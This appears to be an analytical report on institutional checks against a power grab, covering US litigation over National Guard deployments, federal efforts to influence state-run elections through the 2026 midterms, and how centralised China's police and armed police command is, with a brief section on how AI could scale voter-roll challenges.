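On 7 June 2025, after a day of increasingly unruly protests over immigration raids, Trump federalized part of the California Guard under section 12406. WBHM's *An appeals court backs Trump's control of the California National Guard* reports that he eventually called up about 4,000 Guard members and sent 700 Marines, all over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. According to Fortune (2025), no president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965. That year, Lyndon Johnson used Alabama's Guard to protect civil rights marchers whom Governor George Wallace would not protect, so a governor who resists Washington is not necessarily defending the Constitution.

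California sued on 9 June. Three days later Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return control of the Guard to the state. Breyer accepted that there had been some violence but found that the protests "fall far short of rebellion". He held that Trump had exceeded his authority under the statute and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

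The order never took effect. On 19 June a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, let Trump keep the troops while the case continued. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the three judges unanimously rejected the government's broadest argument, that courts could not review the decision to federalize the Guard at all. They would not accept that a president could do so without any evidence, Reason (2025) reports. But they held that courts must be highly deferential, and should uphold a decision that is a plausible assessment of the facts and law "within a range of honest judgment". By that standard, they found, attacks on federal officers and property had probably left Trump unable to execute the laws. They also thought it was probably enough that the federalization order had gone to the head of the California Guard, who issues orders in the governor's name, rather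 than to Newsom.

In October the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Marsha Berzon objected that the Constitution gives Congress the power to call out the militia, so courts should enforce the limits Congress sets when it delegates that power to a president. Judge Ronald Gould, whose dissent Law & Crime quotes, wrote that the panel's test gave presidents "an almost unfettered ability" to send troops into American cities. He found it hard to imagine a court ruling against a president under that test.

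Meanwhile, after a three-day trial over what the troops were doing, Breyer ruled in September that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, and he prohibited it from using the troops for law enforcement. The government appealed that ruling too. By then it had sent most of the Guard members home but kept about 300, and it later moved some of them to Oregon, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*. On 10 December Breyer ruled against the August and October orders that had extended the deployment (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He found that Los Angeles had been calm for months and that the local police could handle any protests. On this view, a president who relies on an emergency to take a state's troops could keep them only while the emergency continues.

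### Portland and the question of timing

Trump announced in September 2025 that he would send the Guard to Portland, Oregon, where protesters had gathered for months outside an immigration building. Governor Tina Kotek objected and the state sued. Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked the deployment on 4 October. When the administration tried to send federalized California Guard troops instead, she blocked the use of any state's Guard in Oregon.

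Both sides agreed that there had been violence in June, but the protests had become much smaller by September. Immergut thought that the president's order had to respond to conditions at the time he gave it. On 20 October, in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), two of three Ninth Circuit judges concluded that he could consider the whole summer and had probably acted lawfully. One of the two, Ryan Nelson, would have held that courts could not review the president's decision at all. Judge Susan Graber dissented, warning that the ruling "erodes core constitutional principles", including the states' control of their own militias, as quoted in Reason.

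A larger group of Ninth Circuit judges set the panel's decision aside eight days later. Immergut then held a trial and ruled against the administration again in November. The government asked the appeals court to suspend that ruling, but the judges waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case from Chicago.

### Chicago and the Supreme Court

On 4 October 2025, Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect immigration officers and federal property around Chicago. The next day he added troops from Texas, whose governor supported the operation. Judge April Perry blocked both groups on 9 October. The appeals court for the region let Trump keep the Illinois troops in federal service but would not let him deploy them, and the administration went to the Supreme Court.

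On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Illinois* not to lift the block. The case depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government argued that the term meant civilian officers, such as ICE agents, who it said were plainly struggling in Chicago. In an unsigned opinion, five justices concluded that it probably meant the regular military.

This reading makes section 12406 much harder to use. A president would have to be unable to execute the laws with the army before calling out the Guard, and the justices thought this condition probably applied only where the army could lawfully execute the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the army from doing so. The president would therefore need some other legal authority to use soldiers as police before taking a state's Guard.

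The administration relied on its inherent power to protect federal personnel and property. But like earlier administrations, it also maintained that such protection does not count as "executing the laws" under the Posse Comitatus Act. The justices wrote that if this was right, it was hard to see how the same protection could count as executing the laws under section 12406.

The interim order kept the troops off the streets while the lawsuit continued. The justices described only what the statute "likely" meant, and they explicitly declined to decide whether courts may review a president's findings. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), which reproduces a press release from Newsom's office, therefore overstates the result by saying the Supreme Court held the Illinois federalization illegal. Still, lower courts normally follow such an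 order in similar disputes. As NPR's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* put it, for the time being the president could not send the Guard into Illinois without the governor's permission.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He would have said only that Trump had not yet found the military, rather than civilian officers, unable to do the job. A president could fix that with a new finding, and Kavanaugh thought presidents had great discretion to make one. He also imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and the army too far away. Under the majority's reasoning, a president presumably still could not call up the nearby Guard under section 12406.

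Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, dissented. He objected that Illinois had earlier accepted the government's meaning of "regular forces" and changed its position only after the Court asked about it. Even if the words did mean the military, he argued, a legal obstacle can make someone "unable" to act, just as a good driver with a suspended licence is unable to drive to work. He thought the majority's reading was perverse because it let Guard members arrest migrants but not protect officers from attack, which he considered better work for soldiers. He also argued, relying on *Martin v. Mott*, that judges owed the president's decision far more respect than Perry had given it.

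Alito also had stronger facts than critics of the deployment usually admit. More than 30 federal officers had been injured by early October. On 4 October drivers boxed in a Border Patrol vehicle and rammed it, and Chicago police said in a dispatch that no units would respond. The anti-commandeering rule lets a city withhold help from federal officers, but here the lack of help became part of the argument for sending soldiers. In a separate dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch listed several basic unsettled questions about the statute, including whether courts could review the president's declaration and by what standard.

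### The Ninth Circuit's second decision

The administration obeyed the order. On 31 December Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he said federal forces might return. The Ninth Circuit formally returned the California troops to Newsom's control, as Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tells Trump California National Guard Members Are No Longer His* describes.

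The original Los Angeles case was still pending. The Justice Department tried to drop its appeal, but the Ninth Circuit refused and ruled on 23 October 2026, according to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (Moore, 2026). A divided panel upheld Breyer's preliminary injunction against the deployment. It found that the June 2025 federalization was likely unlawful and that it violated the separation of powers, as Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports. Because the injunction was preliminary, the panel was judging who would probably win, not issuing a final verdict.

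The panel rejected Trump's claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles because it did not consider the claim a plausible assessment within the "range of honest judgment". Gould had called a test in nearly the same words almost limitless a year earlier, but the ruling showed that it did place some limit on the president. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, by the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026), notes that the ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had left months before. Somin considers it important mainly because the judges confirmed that they could review such decisions, gave the president only limited deference and defined "rebellion" narrowly. The decision binds federal courts only in the nine western states, and the Supreme Court could still disagree.

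These cases give mixed evidence about courts as a safeguard. In Chicago, a judge stopped the deployment within five days. In Los Angeles, the troops stayed under federal command for more than six months, and the appeals court took over sixteen months to find that Trump had probably acted unlawfully. A faction trying to keep a defeated president in office might need soldiers for only a few weeks, so the outcome would depend heavily on the first judge and on whether higher courts left that judge's order in force. It would also depend on the president obeying, because judges have no troops and the federal marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department.

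### Willing governors, ready units and the Insurrection Act

None of these rulings stops a president from using the Guard where the governor agrees. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, let his Guard join a federal anti-crime operation in Memphis in October 2025. A state judge ruled against that deployment under Tennessee law, but the troops stayed while the state appealed. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, asked for troops in New Orleans, and about 350 Guard members arrived at the end of December, a week after the Supreme Court's order. Several Republican governors also sent troops to Washington, D.C., during the takeover of its police. A federal judge ruled against that deployment in November 2025, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025). In January 2026 the administration extended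 the deployment, then about 2,500 troops, to the end of the year.

In 2026 Republicans held 26 of the 50 governorships, so a Republican president could have asked more than half the states for help without a legal fight. But governors of the states where the president most wanted troops would often have refused.

The administration has also prepared the Guard for faster use. An executive order of 25 August 2025 told the defense secretary to ensure that every state's Guard could help quell civil disturbances, and to create a standing quick-reaction force that could deploy anywhere in the country. In October the Pentagon told the states to train 23,500 Guard members in crowd control by 1 January 2026, about 500 in most states. That is nearly six times the number Trump called up for Los Angeles. States had kept smaller reaction forces for emergencies since the years after 2001, and a governor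 may well want trained troops for a riot. The units stay under the governors' command until a president lawfully federalizes them. But if a president federalizes them, with or without good grounds, they can reach the streets within a day or so, probably before a court has held a hearing.

The Insurrection Act is the largest gap. Kavanaugh noted that the Supreme Court's order did not address it, and that the order might lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less. If so, a ruling that protects governors could lead to the use of troops whom no governor commands. In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke the act in Minneapolis, and the Pentagon put about 1,500 soldiers in Alaska on standby, but he wound down the Minneapolis operation without invoking it.

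In June 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal and other Democrats introduced the Insurrection Act of 2025, which would narrow the conditions for deploying troops, require Congress to approve any lengthy deployment, and give courts a clear role in reviewing deployments. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a presidential veto of the bill.

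## Can a president take over elections that the states run?

A defeated president could use troops to stay in office. Changing the election result would be simpler for a president who controlled the count, but state and local officials register voters, print and count ballots, and declare the winners.

### Who makes the rules

The Constitution's Elections Clause lets each state legislature set the "Times, Places and Manner" of elections to Congress, and Congress change those rules by law. Another clause lets each legislature decide how its state picks presidential electors, the people who formally choose the president. The states also decide who may vote, although constitutional amendments forbid them to exclude people on grounds such as race or sex. None of these provisions gives the president a role.

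Congress has used its power to set a national election day, to make most states offer registration by mail and at driver's licence offices, and to forbid systematic purges of voter lists in the 90 days before a federal election. The anti-commandeering rule protects states' control of elections much less than their control of police, because the Elections Clause expressly lets Congress override state election rules, and courts have let it make state agencies register voters. A president with a loyal majority in Congress could therefore change a great deal lawfully. Trump has pressed Congress to pass the SAVE Act, which would require people to prove their citizenship when they register. According to Axios' *Trump is pulling every lever to reshape U.S. elections* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, estimates that this could keep more than 21 million eligible people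 from voting.

Local offices do most of the practical work of running elections. America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a news tracker, counts more than 10,000 election jurisdictions. As with police agencies, the total overstates how divided the system is. Michigan and Wisconsin, where cities and townships run elections, account for about a third of the jurisdictions, while Los Angeles County alone has more than five million registered voters. Every local office must also follow state law, usually under the supervision of an elected secretary of state.

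Federal agencies have only supporting roles in elections, and none of them counts votes. The Justice Department enforces voting laws, the Department of Homeland Security holds immigration records, and the Postal Service carries mail ballots. The small Election Assistance Commission distributes money and maintains a national registration form.

### One vote in Georgia

A vote for president in Georgia depends on many officials, and each could refuse to help a faction.

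| Stage | Who acts | What they could refuse to do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | County registrars, using a statewide list | Cancel the registration of an eligible voter |
| Voting | Poll workers and, for mail ballots, county staff | Turn the voter away or set the ballot aside |
| Counting | County election staff | Leave out valid ballots or add false ones |
| County certification | County election board | Sign false totals |
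| State certification | Secretary of state | Change the statewide result |
| Naming electors | Governor | Certify the losing candidate's electors |
| Final count | Congress, with the vice president presiding | Reject the state's electoral votes |

The same officials could also refuse to accept an honest result. State laws therefore make certification a duty and provide safeguards in case an official refuses (Miller Karalunas 2024, *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States*). When the board of Cochise County, Arizona, missed its deadline in 2022, a judge ordered it to certify, and it complied the same day. State prosecutors later charged two of its members.

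After the midterms of November 2026, Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to certify the results. The refusals had no effect because state law requires only a majority of each county board to sign, according to Robinson (2026), *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*. Boulder's Republicans objected that the board could not check signatures, software or who had handled the ballots, and that the audit covered only races with wide margins, but they did not allege fraud.

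Audits make false totals hard to hide. America 2.0 notes that nearly every American vote is on paper and that every state audits its results. Colorado uses a risk-limiting audit, in which teams from both parties compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' records of them. With one common method, if the teams find no errors, the number of ballots they must check to have at most a 5 percent chance of missing a wrong result is about 6.2 divided by the margin. A 10-point margin (0.10) requires about 62 ballots, and a margin of a quarter of a point requires about 2,500. A faction that changed the totals would also have to replace the paper ballots or stop anyone from looking at them.

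### The refusals of 2020

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about five million. Counties counted every paper ballot by hand and then recounted them by machine, and Biden won each time. On 2 January 2021 President Trump called Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state, and said, "I just want to find 11,780 votes." He also suggested that Raffensperger was taking a criminal risk by not acting. Raffensperger replied that Trump's data were wrong. Governor Brian Kemp, also a Republican, had already refused to call a special session of the legislature to appoint different electors.

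Republicans elsewhere refused too. Rusty Bowers, the speaker of Arizona's House, would not help replace the state's electors without evidence of fraud. Aaron Van Langevelde, a member of Michigan's canvassing board, voted to certify Biden's win, saying the law gave the board no authority to do anything else. The Justice Department's leaders would not send Georgia a letter falsely claiming that the department had significant concerns about the state's vote. They threatened to resign if Trump promoted the official who had drafted it.

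These officials cited the law, the evidence and their oaths, but refusing was also easier because, like local police chiefs, they did not work for Trump and each could refuse alone. Biden had 306 electoral votes and needed 270, so Trump had to overturn the results in at least three states. Overturning Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin would have produced a 269–269 tie. A closer election would give much less protection. In 2000 the presidency depended on 537 votes in Florida, so a faction would have needed to capture only that state's officials.

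Some of those who refused suffered politically for it. Michigan Republicans did not renominate Van Langevelde, and Bowers lost a primary in 2022. Georgia's legislature removed Raffensperger as chair of the State Election Board, although voters re-elected both him and Kemp. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that has fought Trump's election policies in court, believes many of the safeguards of 2020 are gone or badly weakened.

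### Two executive orders

In March 2025 Trump ordered the Election Assistance Commission to require documentary proof of citizenship from anyone using the national voter registration form. Federal courts blocked the requirement because the Constitution leaves such rules to Congress and the states. In July 2026 he pushed out the commission's remaining members. The Brennan Center points out that the agency can do little without them. States lose a source of help, but nobody is left who could lawfully change the form for him.

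A second order, in March 2026, relied on agencies that the president controls more directly. It directed Homeland Security to send each state a list of citizens eligible to vote there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Supreme Court lifts a judicial hurdle to Trump's mail-in ballot curbs*. It also led to a Postal Service rule under which the agency would refuse to deliver a state's ballots unless the state used new envelopes with trackable barcodes, according to Hutzler (2026), in *The midterms are over, but Trump’s legal assault on voting continues*. The administration presented the order as a way to keep noncitizens from voting. Attorneys general from 24 states sued, arguing that it usurped the states' power over elections.

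On 24 August, ten weeks before the midterms, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the states lacked standing (the legal right to bring the case) to challenge Trump's mail-in ballot order. The states lost one of the injunctions protecting them, but the Court did not decide whether the order was lawful (St. George, *What's next after Supreme Court clears path for Trump mail-in ballot order*, 2026). A separate injunction still blocked the order, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Gets Significant Early Win in Mail-In Ballot Case from Supreme Court*. On 14 September the Court kept the postal rule on hold for the midterms, as the states wanted, and said the government was unlikely to succeed (Roll Call, *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall*, 2026). The dispute over the rule's legality is now back in the lower courts.

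### The demand for voter rolls

The Justice Department also sought the states' full voter rolls, including private details such as Social Security numbers. It sued 30 states, according to *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own*, a Bloomberg Opinion column (Klas, 2026). The department said it needed the data to enforce federal laws that require states to make a reasonable effort to remove voters who have died or moved. States objected that they, not Washington, maintain the rolls, and that handing them over would violate voters' privacy.

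Hutzler reports that the department had lost all 28 of its district court cases decided by 11 November 2026, while suits against Hawaii and Idaho were still pending. An appeals court rejected its demand for Michigan's voter roll in June, but Harding (2026) notes in *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls* that the case could reach the Supreme Court.

Other states handed over their rolls voluntarily, so the department could begin a national collection without winning in court. In October, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down its policy of checking state rolls against immigration databases and pressing states to remove voters (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*). Her ruling also barred the department from using the volunteered rolls in this programme (Rivas, 2026, *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*). The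 department has appealed. However, CBS News also reports that the Supreme Court allowed the use of a database to review voter rolls.

Homeland Security runs the main federal tool for checking citizenship, SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which is separate from the SAVE Act. Agencies originally used it to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits, usually one person at a time. In 2025 the administration linked SAVE to Social Security records, made it free for states, and let them check large numbers of voters at once. Texas checked its roll of more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens", about 0.015 percent of the roll. County officials soon found that some of these people had already proved their citizenship when they applied for a driver's licence.

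Noncitizens may not vote in federal elections, but a few register, so states have a good reason to check voters' citizenship. On 2 November 2026, FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia arrest among 63 in alleged U.S. election-related crimes* (2026) reported federal charges against 63 people nationwide, including a Mexican national accused of illegal voting activity. But the checks can wrongly identify citizens as noncitizens, partly because Social Security records are often out of date for people who became citizens after getting their number.

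The administration's claims about noncitizens were far larger than these cases. Klas reports that Homeland Security alleged more than 250,000 potential noncitizens were on the voter rolls of California, New Jersey, Nevada and Pennsylvania, and that state officials found the claim untrue after checking. *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed* (Bauer, 2026) reports that Nevada's review reduced a claim of thousands to zero. The Justice Department conceded that its California list had a "high" error rate.

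### The search in Fulton County

A county can refuse a request for records and fight a lawsuit over them, but it has to comply with a search warrant. In January 2026 the FBI searched the election centre of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, and seized ballots and other records from the 2020 election. The administration described this as a criminal investigation of that election. The FBI later directed field offices across the country to assign 260 employees to the investigation (FOX 5 Atlanta's *FBI assigns 260 staffers to Georgia election investigation* (2026)).

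The Justice Department also demanded the names and contact details of thousands of people who had worked on the election. A federal judge blocked that demand in July (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Judge blocks DOJ from getting 2020 Fulton election worker data*, 2026). According to the Brennan Center, the judge called the subpoenas "staggering" and the effort a "fishing expedition".

Fulton County was resisting Georgia's State Election Board as well as the federal government. Trump's allies now have a majority on the board, which had tried for more than two years to get records from the same election. On 24 November a judge ordered the county to give the board a digital copy of what the FBI had taken (PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026)). Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026) reports that a judge then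 halted the handover hours before it was due.

The search could not change the result of an election held five years earlier. But if agents took ballots the day after an election, they could remove the evidence needed for a recount. A judge has to approve a warrant, but normally hears only the government's side first.

### The midterms of November 2026

The pressure grew before the midterms. Federal agents visited election offices and pressed officials to set ballots aside, and the administration threatened officials with prosecution (Nissenbaum 2026, *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear*). The administration also asked the Supreme Court to stop California from counting about 20,000 disputed ballots, but the Court refused within a day, with no noted dissents. America 2.0 reports that in other cases judges barred Homeland Security from sending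 states lists of alleged noncitizens and dismissed an attempt to hold back Alaska's Senate result. The night before the vote, the full Ninth Circuit restored an order barring threats against election officials.

Many election officials had feared that the federal government would send armed agents to polling places, seize ballots during the count or invoke the Insurrection Act. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to station troops or other armed federal personnel at the polls, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. The confrontation officials had prepared for never came, according to Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*. About 123 million people voted, and Democrats won decisively. Trump said he would accept the results, but within days he was reposting comments that questioned them.

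The courts did much to stop the executive orders and the demands for data. By mid-October, Steele (2026), in *Here's What 34 Courts Have Said About the Trump Administration's Attempts*, had counted 34 district court decisions against the administration's efforts. Twelve of the judges were Republican appointees, including eight appointed by Trump. Bauer also credits resistance from state and local Republicans and the collapse of the administration's claims about noncitizens.

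It is less clear why nobody tried to seize ballots or overturn the count. Huseman writes that election officials do not know whether their preparations deterred the government. Jonathan Diaz of the Campaign Legal Center, which fought the administration in court, told Klas that it is much harder to overturn an election after losing by a wide margin. The midterms are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a few thousand votes in one state decided a presidential election. The process was also unfinished in early December, because each chamber of Congress judges its own members' elections and the new members do not take their seats until 3 January 2027.

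### What AI changes

There is no public evidence that advanced AI matched any of these records. Ordinary software can compare two lists, and a few people can already challenge many voters. A 2021 Georgia law confirmed that one person could file any number of registration challenges. ProPublica reported in 2023 that six activists had filed about 89,000 of the nearly 100,000 challenges made in the state since then.

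AI could take over more of the work that follows a match, which includes deciding whether two records with different spellings belong to the same person, searching for other evidence, writing a challenge and responding to objections. Suppose the states' rolls are pooled into a file of 200 million registrations, a search flags 1 percent of them, and a person needs half an hour for each case. The work would take a million hours, or about a year for 500 people. A large team of AI agents might finish it in days, with no employees who could object to the purpose or tell a reporter.

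A larger search would produce more errors. If only one registration in a thousand were wrongly flagged, 200,000 eligible voters would be affected, many times Biden's margin in Georgia. A registrar would still have to cancel each registration, and could refuse. But a small county office that received 20,000 well-written challenges in a month might be unable to examine them properly. AI could also help that office by finding citizenship records that a hurried search missed, although small counties would probably get good tools later than the federal government.

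A faction might also use the list without removing any voters. Before an election, it could publish the names of thousands of supposed noncitizens in every close county, then cite them afterwards as a reason to reject the result. The claims about Nevada and California failed partly because states had time to check them. AI would make such lists easier to produce and more convincing, and a faction could release them too late for a proper check. So far, no one has documented a faction doing this.

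### When the states are the problem

State control also gives state officials the power to subvert an election. Klas counts 99 election deniers who won office in November 2026, including the governors of Florida, Alabama, Idaho, South Carolina and Tennessee. A governor and a secretary of state working together could do far more damage in their own state than a president could from outside. A legislature could even decide, before an election, to choose the state's presidential electors itself. Several legislatures did so in the early republic, and the federal Constitution still allows it, though a state's own constitution may not. In a close election, subverting one state could change the national result, and the main remaining obstacles would be the courts and Congress.

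Election officials also cannot stop a faction that ignores the result. A president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not an election was held, but county clerks cannot remove anyone from the White House. They can, however, produce a result that is public, certified and hard to fake. Singh's account of coups suggests that such a result matters even if soldiers decide the outcome, because it gives officers a reason to expect one another to back the certified winner.

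## How unified is China's security hierarchy?

China has no competitive national election that could remove its leader, so control of the country depends on the Communist Party's hold over the police, the armed police and the army. On paper these bodies form a single hierarchy, and the armed forces work roughly that way in practice. The ordinary police, however, work mostly for the city or county that pays them, and Beijing controls them more through the party officials who run those places than through the police ministry.

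### Who appoints and who pays

The party outranks the government at every level. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders in Beijing, sets policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, carries it out through the ministries. Each province, prefecture (usually a large city and the counties around it) and county has a party committee led by a secretary. Party committees generally appoint the leading officials one level down, so Beijing chooses provincial leaders, provinces choose prefectural leaders, and prefectures choose county leaders.

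| Body | Main work | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Coordinates police, courts, prosecutors and state security for the party | Central party leadership | Beijing |
| Ministry of Public Security | National police policy and major cases | Central party leadership; state bodies make the formal appointment | Beijing |
| Provincial, city and county public security bureaus | Ordinary policing | Party committees, after hearing the police bureau above | Mostly the government at the same level |
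| Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus | Spying, catching spies, political security | Central party leadership for the ministry, and the ministry for its bureaus | The ministry, since about 2017 |
| People's Armed Police | Unrest, guarding, emergencies | Central Military Commission | Mostly Beijing |
| People's Liberation Army | War | Central Military Commission | Beijing |

The Political and Legal Affairs Commission, run by Politburo member Chen Wenqing, steers the other civilian bodies but has no officers on the street. When its members met on 2 November 2026, they stressed the party's "absolute leadership" over their work, according to Xinhua's *陈文清主持召开中央政法委员会全体会议* (2026). The police minister, the president of the supreme court and the chief prosecutor all attended, so the people who arrest, charge and try a suspect take direction from the same party body. Provinces, prefectures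 and counties have their own commissions.

The police minister, Wang Xiaohong, also sits on the Secretariat, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police chief meets Vietnamese counterpart* (2026). The Secretariat handles the party leadership's daily business. The State Council formally appoints his deputies, and it named Lyu Wuqin a vice minister, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). The ministry has bureaus below it for each province, prefecture and county, with neighbourhood stations below those.

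Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission and presents senior officers with their promotions in person. In July 2026 he promoted two officers to general at a ceremony, according to Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026). ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that by October the commission had only one general left, Zhang Shengmin, whom the party then raised to the Politburo.

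### One police chief, two superiors

Under dual leadership, a local police bureau answers both to the bureau above it and to the local party committee and government. Suppose a prefecture's police bureau tells a county police chief to investigate a chemical plant whose owner has hired men to beat up protesting villagers. The plant pays a large share of the county's taxes, and the county party secretary tells the chief not to investigate.

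Both instructions are legitimate, so the chief has to consider what each superior can do. The political scientist Yuhua Wang (2014) explains in *Empowering the Police* that when a local party committee chooses police leaders, the rules allow the police bureau above only to make suggestions, which the committee is supposed to consider. The county also provides most of the chief's budget, including the money for the investigation.

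If the chief goes ahead anyway and the secretary tries to remove the chief, the prefecture's police bureau can object. A serious disagreement over personnel may then go up to the prefecture, where the party committee decides it rather than the police bureau. Most chiefs in this position would probably drop the case.

But the secretary also answers to superiors, who judge local leaders largely on economic growth and social stability, and a large protest is a "black mark" on an official's career. If the villagers march on the prefecture's offices, the secretary may want the investigation too. If the prefecture's party secretary makes the plant a priority, the county secretary has to give way, and the chief follows. An order from Beijing is therefore most likely to reach a county police station when it comes down through the party committees.

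The party has also made police chiefs more powerful within their localities. In 2003 the Central Committee encouraged local committees to give police chiefs a seat among the top party or government leaders of their province, prefecture or county. Wang, who compiled biographies of provincial police chiefs from 1992 to 2012, finds that chiefs with such a seat bargained more successfully for money. He argues that the party wanted to tie their interests to its own in case of revolt. A seat also strengthens a county chief's position relative to the county party secretary, because the prefecture's party committee normally appoints officials of that rank. According to Dui Hua, a human rights group, police chiefs in many counties also led the local political and legal committee, which oversees the police, though a 2010 party directive put that arrangement's future in doubt.

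Much of this evidence is more than a decade old, and Xi has centralised a great deal since, but the basic arrangement seems to have survived. *The Chinese Police Organisation at Home and Abroad* (2024), a briefing for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, still describes policing as only partly centralised, because resources are short and the ministry shares control with local governments.

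### Local money and local officers

China's finance ministry put domestic security spending, which includes police, courts, prosecutors and prisons, at about 1.1 trillion yuan in 2016. The central government spent about 174 billion of that directly. In *Corralling the People's Armed Police* (China Brief, 2018), Adrian Zenz finds that ordinary police accounted for around half of all domestic security spending and the armed police for a little under a fifth. Beijing paid 73.2 percent of the armed police's 178 billion yuan, or about 130 billion. That left about 44 billion of direct central spending for ordinary police, courts, prosecutors, prisons and state security, less than 5 percent of the total spent on them. Some of the local money comes from central transfers, so local governments control more of the spending than they raise themselves.

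Even in Xinjiang, the western region where Beijing has imposed some of its harshest security measures, the regional government spent 17.5 billion yuan on ordinary police in 2016 and only 1.5 billion on the armed police. Zenz estimates that Beijing spent another 10 to 20 billion on the armed police there, but this depends on a rough guess at how many of them were in the region.

China has fewer police per head than the United States. Wang puts the total at 1.6 million in 2006, or about 120 per 100,000 people. American state and local agencies had about 240 sworn officers per 100,000 people in 2018, or about 280 including federal officers.

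It is unclear whom the Chinese total includes. According to a footnote in Wang's article, it covers the armed police, and only about 500,000 of the 1.6 million were ordinary police. That is hard to believe, because it would mean there were 1.1 million armed police when the government reported 660,000. Chinese officials have since spoken of about two million ordinary police, or roughly 140 per 100,000 people. Adding half a million armed police raises that to about 180, still well below the American level. None of these figures includes auxiliary police, whom local governments hire on contract to patrol and direct traffic under officers' supervision, so the totals understate the number of people in uniform on Chinese streets.

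Local police handle most protests without help from Beijing or elsewhere. One county chief told Wang that he had split his officers into three teams to stop villagers from protesting. Some posed as villagers and talked to the leaders, some publicised party policy, and the rest, whom he called "liars", spread rumours that the government would soon solve the villagers' problems if they stopped.

### How Beijing took over state security

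Beijing could centralise the ordinary police if it chose to, because it has already centralised the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency. *The Power Vertical* (Schwarck, 2024) traces that change. From the ministry's creation in 1983, its local bureaus were under the dual leadership of the ministry and local party committees, with the committees firmly in charge. Between 1997 and 2004, one city bureau in Guangxi spent an average of 40.4 million yuan a year on salaries and other running costs, which came from local funds, and just 1.43 million on operations, which the ministry helped pay for.

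The ministry provided money but got little obedience in return. Local leaders appointed friends, suppressed reports that made them look bad and obstructed checks on foreign investors for fear of scaring them away. In 2000 Beijing put city bureaus under provincial ones, and in about 2016–17 it put the provincial bureaus under the ministry. The ministry now controls appointments, budgets and oversight throughout the system, an arrangement known as vertical leadership.

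Direct evidence of the second reform is sparse, so Schwarck pieced it together from speeches, local documents and the disappearance of state security bureaus from provincial governments' plans. The local bureaus still sit on local political and legal commissions and probably still take some requests from them. But a party secretary who wants to stop an operation can no longer order the local bureau to drop it and must persuade the ministry instead.

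### The armed police before 2018

The People's Armed Police went through a similar change, which matters more to a faction because the force has armoured vehicles and helicopters. According to Wuthnow (2022), *Who Commands the Gun?*, the most detailed study of the change, the force began in 1982 as part of the public security system, and local authorities largely controlled its operations. It performed poorly during the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and Beijing later tightened control over its personnel. But local police directors still served as first political commissars, the senior party officers, of the armed police units at their level.

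A 1997 directive limited how many armed police each level of government could call out. Under one local plan based on it, a city government could use fewer than 100 and the provincial police bureau fewer than 300. Using up to 1,000 required approval from the provincial party committee and government.

Some local officials used the People's Armed Police to collect taxes, enforce the one-child policy and seize land illegally. In December 2005, after a land dispute in Shanwei, in the southern province of Guangdong, security forces killed more than a dozen villagers. A 2009 law barred counties from mobilising the force and discouraged its use in minor disputes. In 2012 Wang Lijun, Chongqing's former police chief, fled to the American consulate in Chengdu, in another province, with damaging information about Bo Xilai, Chongqing's party chief and a rival of Xi. Bo sent armed police after him, using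 part of a national force outside his own territory for a private purpose.

### The 2018 reform

Until the end of 2017, the State Council and the Central Military Commission shared control of the armed police. On 1 January 2018 the commission took sole control of the force, including its operations, budget, size and composition. Police officials left the party committees of armed police units, and local officials lost the power to call those units out.

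That year Beijing also moved the force's firefighting, forestry and hydropower units to civilian bodies and gave it the coast guard. Its main remaining jobs were guarding, handling unrest and counterterrorism. It is still separate from the army, as DW's *Chinese Communist Party controls paramilitary police* (2017) reported when Beijing announced the reform. A 2020 law codified the new command structure and allowed the army's regional commands to direct the force in wartime.

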